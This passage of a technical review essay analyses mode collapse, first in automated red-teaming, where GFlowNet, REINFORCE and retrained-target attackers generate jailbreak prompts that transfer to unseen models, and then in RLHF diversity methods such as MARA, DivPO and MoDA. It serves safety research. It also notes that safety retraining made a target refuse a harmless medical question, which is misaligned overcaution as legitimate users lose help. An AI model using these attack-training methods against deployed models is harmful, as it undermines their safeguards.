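The finished attacker therefore imitates a filtered collection of prompts found by the GFlowNet, rather than sampling in proportion to reward. The GFlowNet seems to be needed to build that collection, since against Llama 2 it collected 9,021 prompts while the curiosity attacker collected none.

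The table shows how often attacks developed against Gemma 2B worked on it and on three models that the attackers had never seen.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five example attacks | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| REINFORCE | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Curiosity terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet and smoothing | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

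Without smoothing, the GFlowNet did worse against Gemma than a model given only five examples. The smoothed GFlowNet was the best attacker on nine of the ten unseen models, of which the table shows three. REINFORCE's one prompt worked on only one of the ten, Mistral. In the run against Llama 2, the smoothed GFlowNet succeeded 63% of the time, with a mean embedding distance of 0.68. The curiosity attacker had a higher distance, 0.85, but none of its prompts worked.

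Lee and colleagues safety-tuned copies of Gemma 2B, training each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attacker. The copy trained on the smoothed GFlowNet's prompts resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and the other copies could not resist the smoothed GFlowNet's attacks.

*Active Attacks* repeated this comparison on four newer models. On average, models trained on the GFlowNet's prompts blocked 93% of REINFORCE's attacks and 84% of the curiosity attacker's. Models trained on the curiosity attacker's prompts blocked only 61% of the GFlowNet's attacks.

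### Gibberish, noise and the normalising constant

*Stable-GFlowNet* argues that GFlowNets themselves collapse in red teaming, because they have to estimate Z and because their rewards are noisy. A bad estimate of Z does disturb training, even when the attacker already has the right probabilities, which are 53% and 47% in the example. If the attacker estimates Z as 1 instead of 1.7, the expression in the loss is −0.53 for both attacks, so training raises the probability of whichever one it samples. These changes cancel out over many of the attacker's own samples, but not in a single batch, so the attacker drifts by chance. Prompts from a replay buffer make this worse, because the changes they cause don't cancel out even on average.

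The proposed solution compares two prompts at a time:

loss(x₁, x₂) = (log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂)))².

Z appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the loss in the example is zero whenever the first attack is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as the second. *Stable-GFlowNet* proves that this loss has the same solution as the older one if all rewards are positive and the attacker gives every prompt a positive probability.

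As with the KL penalty, a positive probability is a weak guarantee against collapse. If the attacker splits its probability 90/10 between two attacks, the average loss over pairs of its own samples is about 0.8. If the second attack's probability falls to one in a million, the average loss is only about 0.0004, because the attacker almost never writes that attack. Here too, a replay buffer has to supply the missing comparisons.

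One of the two reward filters skips any pair of prompts whose log-rewards differ by less than a set threshold, because randomness in the target model's responses could explain a small difference. With a threshold of 0.2, training would never directly compare the two attacks in the example, whose log-rewards differ by 0.12. Training could still produce the right ratio by comparing each of them with a third prompt that scores much lower.

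The other filter removes gibberish, which is a particular problem for an attacker that samples in proportion to reward. Toxicity classifiers may give nonsense a score of 0.2 or 0.3, and there are a great many possible nonsense strings. If a million of them each scored 0.2, their combined weight would be 200,000, against 1.7 for the two real attacks, so the attacker would write a real attack about once in 118,000 prompts. A reward maximiser doesn't have this problem once it has found something that scores 0.9.

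Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability keeps gibberish out, but it also excludes many sensible prompts. *Stable-GFlowNet* instead averages the reference model's log-probabilities for the few least likely tokens in a prompt, and sets the reward to nearly zero if the average is too low. Other prompts keep their full reward. The table gives the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts.

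| Reward | Trajectory-balance loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity times reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Toxicity, with a minimum probability for the whole prompt | 65 | 78 |
| Toxicity, with a minimum for the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Adding the noise filter to the last combination raised the count to 121. Changing the loss helped, but changing the reward helped more. With the older loss, replacing the multiplication with a threshold raised the count from 14 to 65, whereas the pairwise loss without a threshold reached only 20. This fits the problem Lee and colleagues had with their three example prompts, and their smoothing phase also replaces the multiplication with a threshold. The proof that both losses have the same solution applies only when the reward is the same, so much of the improvement comes from aiming at a different distribution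 rather than from reaching the old one more reliably.

Better evidence about Z comes from outside red teaming. When the researchers trained GFlowNets to build small molecules, the older loss did not converge with the constant starting at 0, and began to converge only when they started it at 10.

In the main red-teaming experiment, the attacker and the target were both Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. Two attacks counted as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above about 0.7. The last column shows the number of successes divided by the number of distinct attacks.

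| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks | Successes per distinct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with curiosity terms | 37% | 4 | 94 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33 | 21 |
| Older GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | 54 |
| Pairwise loss and both filters | 93% | 134 | 7 |

The new attacker found over seven times as many distinct attacks as the older GFlowNet, at about the same success rate. Its lead was smaller on gpt-oss-20B, which none of the methods compared had trained against. It succeeded there with 90 distinct attacks, compared with 69 for Rainbow Teaming and 78 for a model given only example attacks.

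As before, safety training on the new attacker's prompts transferred better than training on the older GFlowNet's. After the target learned to refuse the new attacker's prompts, 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's still worked, compared with 22.5% of the new attacker's when the training was the other way round.

### Retraining the target so that old attacks stop paying

According to *Active Attacks*, GFlowNets also keep targeting the failures that are easiest to find, and a more stable loss would not fix this. All six GFlowNet prompts that the paper prints for one target ask how to find out where someone lives, so they differ in wording but belong to the same category of harm. Once such prompts earn a high reward, training does little to push the attacker toward weaknesses that are harder to exploit.

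The proposed remedy changes the target model instead of the attacker's reward. One full run has 5,000 attacker steps and works as follows:

1. A GFlowNet attacker trains against the target model for 1,000 steps, and every prompt that works goes into a permanent collection.
2. The target model writes a refusal to each prompt in the collection and trains on these refusals for 200 steps, with 1,024 examples per step.
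3. The attacker returns to its starting parameters, and the researchers empty its replay buffer.
4. The new attacker trains against the retrained target, which now refuses the earlier attacks.

Four rounds of retraining give five attackers in succession. A final attacker then learns to imitate the prompts the five collected, as in Lee and colleagues' smoothing phase. The retraining added 78 minutes to a run of 22 and a half hours.

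In the example with two attacks, the first attacker might mostly write the one that scores 0.9. If retraining lowers that attack's score to 0.01, an attacker that samples in proportion to the score will write the other one 99% of the time. A pure reward maximiser would switch to it completely. Each attacker could be narrow while the collection covers both attacks. The target trains on the whole collection at each retraining, which should stop it forgetting how to refuse the first attack while it learns to refuse the second.

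To compare the methods, the researchers trained fresh copies of four target models for each attacker to refuse its prompts, then attacked those copies with the other attacker's prompts. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Target model | Old attacks, after training on the new ones | New attacks, after training on the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.07% | 31% ± 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 24% ± 7 |
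| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65% | 26% ± 37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26% | 31% ± 19 |

The abstract's claim of a more than 400-fold improvement comes from dividing the two numbers in the Qwen row. The exact multiple means little because a success rate of 0.07% is less than one prompt in 1,024, and the new attacks' success varied a lot between runs. But there was an improvement for all four models. Training on prompts developed against the small Qwen model also protected nine larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, which then blocked 97% to 99% of all the attacks.

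A high block rate could be partly due to the model refusing harmless requests. The retrained Qwen model scored about the same as before on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, but none of those tests is designed to detect such refusals. At least one of the successful attack prompts printed in the paper is a harmless medical question about treating tetanus, which suggests that some of the training taught the target to refuse questions it should answer.

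The evidence on diversity also has gaps. The researchers found that embedding distance could be high even when nearly all of an attacker's prompts fell into one category of harm, so they also measured the probability that two prompts belong to different categories. The new method scored much better than the others on this measure. However, the researchers count failed prompts as a separate category, so an attacker whose prompts fail half of the time and otherwise all fall into one category of harm would score about 0.5.

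With a different toxicity classifier, the mean embedding distance was 0.53 for the new method and 0.47 for the ordinary GFlowNet, a modest difference. (The paper gives exactly the same success rate, 87.35%, for this experiment and for one with the usual classifier, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

### Does a changing target prevent collapse?

These results seem to conflict with Tava's, in which retraining the defender only delayed the attacker's narrowing, but the two set-ups differ in almost every way that could affect the outcome.

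| | Tava | *Active Attacks* |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining of the target | About 12 steps after every two attacker updates | 200 steps after every 1,000 attacker steps |
| Attacker's reward | 1 or 0, with a KL weight of 0.005 | Toxicity score, with β at 0.1 |
| Attacker after each retraining | Continues as it was | Starts again from the beginning |
| Goal of each attack | Assigned | Chosen by the attacker |
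| Diversity measured in | One continuously trained attacker | An attacker that imitates all five |

The amount of retraining is the most obvious difference. Tava's defender had at most about 150 training steps per run, and attacks that resembled recent successes kept their advantage after the defender was updated. In *Active Attacks*, a target trained on the final attacker's prompts blocked over 99% of new prompts from the same attacker, so retraining on that scale does stop the kinds of attacks it covers.

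The attackers' objectives differ just as much. In the earlier example of two approaches that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, Tava's KL weight makes the attacker use the better one almost exclusively. With β at 0.1, the split is only 73% to 27%. The difference in objectives can't be the whole explanation, because adding periodic retraining and restarts to REINFORCE and to the curiosity method also produced stronger attacks.

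Restarting the attacker may be as important as retraining the target. An attacker that has narrowed to one approach almost never writes the alternatives, so it may be slow to find them when that approach stops working. A restarted attacker writes them as often as it did at the beginning. Restarts might broaden the collection of attacks even without retraining the target, since separate runs often settle on different attacks, as Tava's did.

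Two other projects have compared learning defenders with fixed ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* trains a single model as both attacker and defender, so learning to defend also changes the attacker. It reports attacks 21.8% more diverse, by an embedding measure, than those from training against a fixed defender. But the attackers that Wallace and colleagues trained often collapsed even against a single learning defender.

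The September 2025 version of *Active Attacks* doesn't test restarting the attacker and retraining the target separately. To separate their effects, researchers would need four runs with the same number of queries to the target: one with only restarts, one with only retraining, one with both and one with neither. They would also need to measure the variety of each attacker's prompts as well as that of the pooled prompts. If restarts alone gave the same coverage as both changes together, retraining the target would be unnecessary for collecting varied attacks. If heavy retraining kept a single, uninterrupted attacker varied, that would be the first good evidence that a changing target prevents collapse rather than just moving it from one attack to the next.

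## Changes to human-feedback training that keep responses varied

An assistant has no target model to retrain, so developers who want varied responses have to change the assistant's own training. Researchers have tried changing the reward, the choice of preference pairs, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the labels the model reads or writes before it answers. They choose what to change based on what they think causes mode collapse. Several of their tests used puzzles or mathematics instead of human preferences, so the results may not carry over to RLHF.

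### Rewards that even out good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues blame the optimal distribution, which magnifies small differences in reward and keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards until that distribution is even. It starts with a quality threshold τ. Of the sampled responses that reach the threshold, the one that the reference model finds most probable becomes the anchor, z. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and each response y that reaches it gets

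R̄(y) = R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The second term is a bonus for answers less probable than the anchor, and it exactly cancels the anchor's advantage under the reference model. In the earlier example, where two right answers start at 60% and 10%, the second answer's reward rises from 1 to 1.18 at β = 0.1, and the optimal distribution gives each of them 50%. The split would be the same if the second answer's original reward had been 1.1, because MARA discards differences in quality above the threshold.

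But MARA gives equal probability to texts, not ideas. If one joke has nine acceptable wordings and another has only one, the first joke gets 90% of the probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended requests with Qwen3-1.7B and a reward model. They added it to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses drawn for the same prompt. The second column shows how many different answers NoveltyBench's classifier found among ten responses.

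| Training | Different answers | Embedding distance | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, forward KL | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

MARA produced more distinct answers than GRPO, but its embedding distance was no higher than GRPO's and was below the untrained model's. The counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so 4.14 is not clearly better than 3.96. The rise to 4.62 is more convincing, but that version also changed the penalty, and the table has no RLOO run with a forward KL and ordinary rewards for comparison. Quality doesn't seem to have suffered, since MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on the reward model used in training but higher on the second one.

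In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha and colleagues instead blame the learning process, in which common outcomes get more reinforcement because they appear more often. Their method, IPS-GRPO, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group:

new reward = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε),

where p̂(o) is the share of the group's samples that have outcome o, and ε stops very rare outcomes from earning enormous rewards.

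The earlier batch of ten contained one correct answer four times, another twice and a wrong answer four times. Their rewards become 2.5, 5 and 0 respectively, with an average of 2 across the batch. Each copy of the first answer now has an advantage of +0.5, and each copy of the second has +3. In total, the second answer gets three times as much reinforcement as the first, whereas ordinary rewards gave it half as much. In theory, training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so rewards of 1 and 1.1 would lead to a split of 48% to 52%.

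This method works only if a program can count how often each outcome occurs. Two stories almost never match word for word, so in a group of 16 stories each one has a share of 1/16. The method then multiplies every reward by the same number, which GRPO's standardisation cancels out. To use it for stories, researchers would need a classifier to identify which ones count as the same.

Reward models cause a second problem because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. Scores of 1 and 2 predict the same human choices as scores of 11 and 12, but a split in proportion to the scores would be 33% to 67% for the first pair and 48% to 52% for the second.

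Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have a known list of valid solutions. With ordinary GRPO, Gemma 3 4B found 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the block structures and 10% of the logical formulas. IPS-GRPO raised these to 44%, 90% and 61%. These figures count only valid solutions, so they don't show whether the model also gave more invalid answers. The 44% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and ε, and the worst was 18%, barely above GRPO.

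### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues want a policy to give responses in proportion to how often people prefer them, but only on questions of opinion, not on those with one correct answer.

They prove that the following objective achieves it, and that any other regulariser that does so differs only by terms that leave the optimum unchanged:

average of r(y) − log π(y).

This objective is the reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, with no reference model. The optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), the same rule the reward model uses to convert its scores into predicted choices. At a weight of 0.1, a 60% preference would become a 98% share of the output.

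Removing the reference model also removes the term that kept the text natural. This objective leaves some probability on each meaningless text, and meaningless texts far outnumber sensible ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

They therefore switched to a conditional version. It applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability is at least α, and uses the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. With α = 0.3 and β = 1, the divergence between Llama-2-7B's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. (A threshold of 0.3 makes sense only for single tokens, since no long response is that probable, whereas the proof covers whole responses.)

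The match was closer, but entropy, which measures how random the output is, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. The entropy figures are so low that they are probably averages per token, in which case the longer responses may have more entropy in total. The extra length might be expected, because an entropy bonus favours kinds of response that can be written in many ways, and there are many more long texts than short ones.

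### Choosing rare responses as the good examples

Developers can also leave the training objective alone and change the examples. DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring of several responses with the lowest-scoring one, however common either of them is. Lanchantin and colleagues want equally good responses to be equally likely, so their Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) takes rarity into account as well:

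1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses within ρ per cent of the top of the score range form a good pool, and those within ρ per cent of the bottom form a poor pool.
3. The most unusual response in the good pool becomes the preferred example.
4. The most typical response in the poor pool becomes the rejected example.

If the scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the good pool starts at 7 and the poor pool ends at 3. At ρ = 0, the method is ordinary DPO. A response can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because a language-model judge picks it out.

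The first test used the request for random people, to which Llama 3.1 8B kept responding with the name Astrid. Every correctly formatted person earned the same reward, so the rule simply ranked rare people above common ones. Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to preserve the format. The table shows the number of different values as a share of valid outputs, for models trained on newly generated responses throughout.

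| Training | First names | Cities | Occupations | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 14% | 28% | 46% |
| DPO | 12% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| DivPO, by rare words | 52% | 45% | 65% | 99.8% |

Averaged over the three columns, variety fell to about a third of the untrained model's level with DPO and rose to more than twice that level with DivPO. DivPO's true gain is probably larger, because fewer than half of the untrained model's 10,000 outputs were valid, and a smaller set usually has a higher share of different values. A reward model gave the untrained and DivPO models' outputs the same average quality score. The variety test is fairly easy for DivPO, because its training favoured rare names, cities and occupations, and the measure counts how many different ones appear.

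In a harder test, the model had to list five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists contained 75% more distinct words than DPO's, but their reward-model score was 6% lower. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the stories contained 15% more distinct words than DPO's and scored about 2% lower. The gap in distinct words was bound to shrink somewhat, because all stories share many common words.

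### Changing the penalty

Raising β is the simplest change, and it limits how much a small advantage in reward can raise an answer's probability. But it also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, including its weaknesses, and doesn't correct unequal starting probabilities among equally good answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues varied β in DPO on the keyword task, no setting gave more variety than DivPO at the same quality.

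An entropy bonus narrows the gap between equally good answers. By the formula given earlier, a bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty reduces a ratio of 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. Xiao and colleagues' first objective is the extreme case, with no KL penalty at all, and it led to gibberish. An entropy bonus also failed to prevent collapse in Sinha and colleagues' grid experiment.

A third option is to change the divergence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame the reverse KL for making policies settle on the first good solution they find. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), adds a term to GRPO that approximates a forward KL within each group of samples. Every response gets a target share,

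p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ exp(r_j/α),

and a current share q_i, calculated by the same kind of formula from its average log-probability per token. The added loss is the mean of (p_i − q_i)². For rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 with α = 0.5, the targets are 44%, 44%, 6% and 6%. The two good responses have equal targets, so the term pulls their probabilities together.

DMPO's benefit may come from its broader target distribution rather than from the direction of the KL. In Li and colleagues' derivation, the target distribution of standard training without an entropy bonus is a single point at the highest reward, so a forward KL to that distribution would have the same narrow solution. DMPO's target is broader because α is above zero. This explanation would fit GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the choice of distribution matters more than the direction of the KL.

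The pull towards equal shares is also weak for long texts. Suppose two 200-token responses have average log-probabilities that differ by 0.01. Their shares are 50.2% and 49.8%, yet one response is more than seven times as likely as the other.

Li and colleagues trained models on optimisation problems such as planning short routes, which have many valid solutions but few good ones. Their quality ratio, which measures how close a solution comes to a near-optimal one, was 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO. With problems presented as images, the ratios were 43.1% and 38.4%. Scores on mathematical reasoning rose by 2.0%. Better solutions suggest that the model explored more, but they are only indirect evidence of variety.

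DPH-RL, the method proposed in *The Choice of Divergence*, uses a forward KL or a related divergence to penalise the policy when it stops giving responses that the starting model gives. Its tests, too, were on reasoning tasks, in mathematics and database queries. The best evidence for using a forward KL on open-ended requests is the last row of GX-Chen and colleagues' table, but the reward had also changed in that row.

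### Training the model to give a labelled kind of response

The remedies so far keep one distribution of responses per prompt and try to broaden it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) takes a different approach with a method called MoDA. Each training prompt appears six times, with instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6" and no description of what the roles are. One model plays all six, and each response earns

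quality reward + λ · gate · distance to the nearest of the other five responses.

The gate is 1 if a reward model's score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on how well the starting model answered the same prompt. Further penalties discourage long answers, language switching and mentions of the role.

Unlike the other remedies, labels can keep responses varied even when the policy has little randomness. This matters because reinforcement learning tends to reduce randomness, and a policy without labels needs it to avoid repeating itself. Each of the six roles could give nearly the same answer every time, and the six answers together would still be varied. Users who want one ordinary answer leave the role out.

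The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results without a reasoning stage. The middle columns are averages over four benchmarks of open-ended chat, creative requests, hypotheses and research ideas.

| Training | Embedding distance | Diversity by a separate classifier | Accuracy on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 0.45 | 66.2% |
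| MoDA | 0.42 | 0.48 | 73.2% |

MoDA raised embedding distance by a factor of about 2.5, but training had rewarded that distance directly. The increase measured with the separate classifier, which uses a different encoder, was only 13%. MoDA's printed examples are also still somewhat alike. Asked for a well-received book, the untrained model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contain "Night" or "Midnight".

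The gain in accuracy is probably less impressive than it looks. More than four-fifths of it comes from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. The starting model did far better on both when it could reason first, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. It is safer to conclude that MoDA did not harm general ability.

The effect on answer quality depended on the task. Quality scores rose from 4.6 to 5.5 on NoveltyBench's creative requests but fell slightly for hypotheses and research ideas, and the research ideas barely became more varied. With reasoning switched on, the average distance between answers to the same open-ended chat prompt reached 0.91, which means their embeddings were nearly perpendicular. Answers that far apart are unlikely to all be good, and the NoveltyBench quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4 in that setting.

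Both the training and the gate seem to matter. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that of an untrained model given the same role instructions. A model trained only on distance, without the gate, was even more varied, but its accuracy fell sharply when it answered in its roles.

Roles don't change the model's default response, so a million people who each ask for one joke without specifying a role may still get the same one. An operator could assign roles at random, but if the model always tells the same joke for a given role, six roles would produce only six jokes.

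*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* has a model write short tags for topic, setting, characters and so on before it answers a user, then write a response that matches them. Springer and colleagues attribute mode collapse to supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model how to answer but also passes on the narrow range of subjects in the examples. During pretraining, they put tags before each passage so the model learns which tags are likely. During fine-tuning, the tags stay in the text but are left out of the loss, so the model learns to write a response that fits the tags without learning to prefer the examples' subjects.

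They trained models from scratch and asked each for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then labelled features of each story, such as character, location and genre. The table gives the average entropy of those labels.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
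| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The method largely preserved general ability. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning at every size. The stories were also more varied at the same judged quality.

Springer and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by fine-tuning models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories, varying how many topics or personas each set contained. With ordinary fine-tuning, sets with fewer topics or personas produced less varied output. When the fine-tuning used tags, the number of personas had almost no effect on variety, and the number of topics had a smaller effect than it did without tags.

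Developers can't get the full benefit of this method by adding it to an existing assistant. When Springer and colleagues used tags in fine-tuning but not in pretraining, the billion-parameter model's entropy was 7.06, less than halfway from its value with ordinary fine-tuning to its value with the full method. The full method also requires another language model to tag the pretraining text. The experiments stopped before preference training. A later round of reinforcement learning would reward some tags more than others, which could narrow the choice of subject again unless developers shielded the tags from those updates too.

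### Human readers and attackers

The studies in this section evaluated responses with programs, embeddings, reward models or language-model judges, and none used human ratings, whereas the tests of verbalized sampling included at least a small set of them. Human ratings would be especially useful for MARA, DivPO and MoDA, because all three can use a reward model to determine which responses are good enough. If that model has learned annotators' preference for typical text, it will reject some good but unusual responses before the diversity rule can favour them.

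The experiments trained assistants, puzzle solvers, reasoning models and, for MARA and IPS-GRPO, generators of drug molecules, but no attackers. Attack researchers have tried similar ideas, however. Some already give a distance reward only to successful attacks, as MoDA's gate does, and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming assigns its attackers a category and style.

MARA would be risky for training an attack generator. Its bonus is largest for prompts with the lowest probability under the reference model, so gibberish that the judge wrongly scored as a successful attack would get a higher reward than a fluent attack that worked.

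IPS-GRPO looks more promising because it would counteract the crowding out of other openings seen in Tava's runs. In the earlier example, 14 of 16 attacks used one opening and succeeded 62% of the time, while the other two succeeded 52% of the time. If a classifier sorted attacks by opening, IPS-GRPO would divide each attack's reward by its group's share of the attacks, which is 0.875 for the common opening and 0.125 for the rest. The rarer attacks would then earn nearly six times as much on average, and training would settle with about 54% of attacks using the common opening and 46% using others. But the attacker could earn the same rewards by changing only its first few words, so the classifier would need to recognise the attack's approach.
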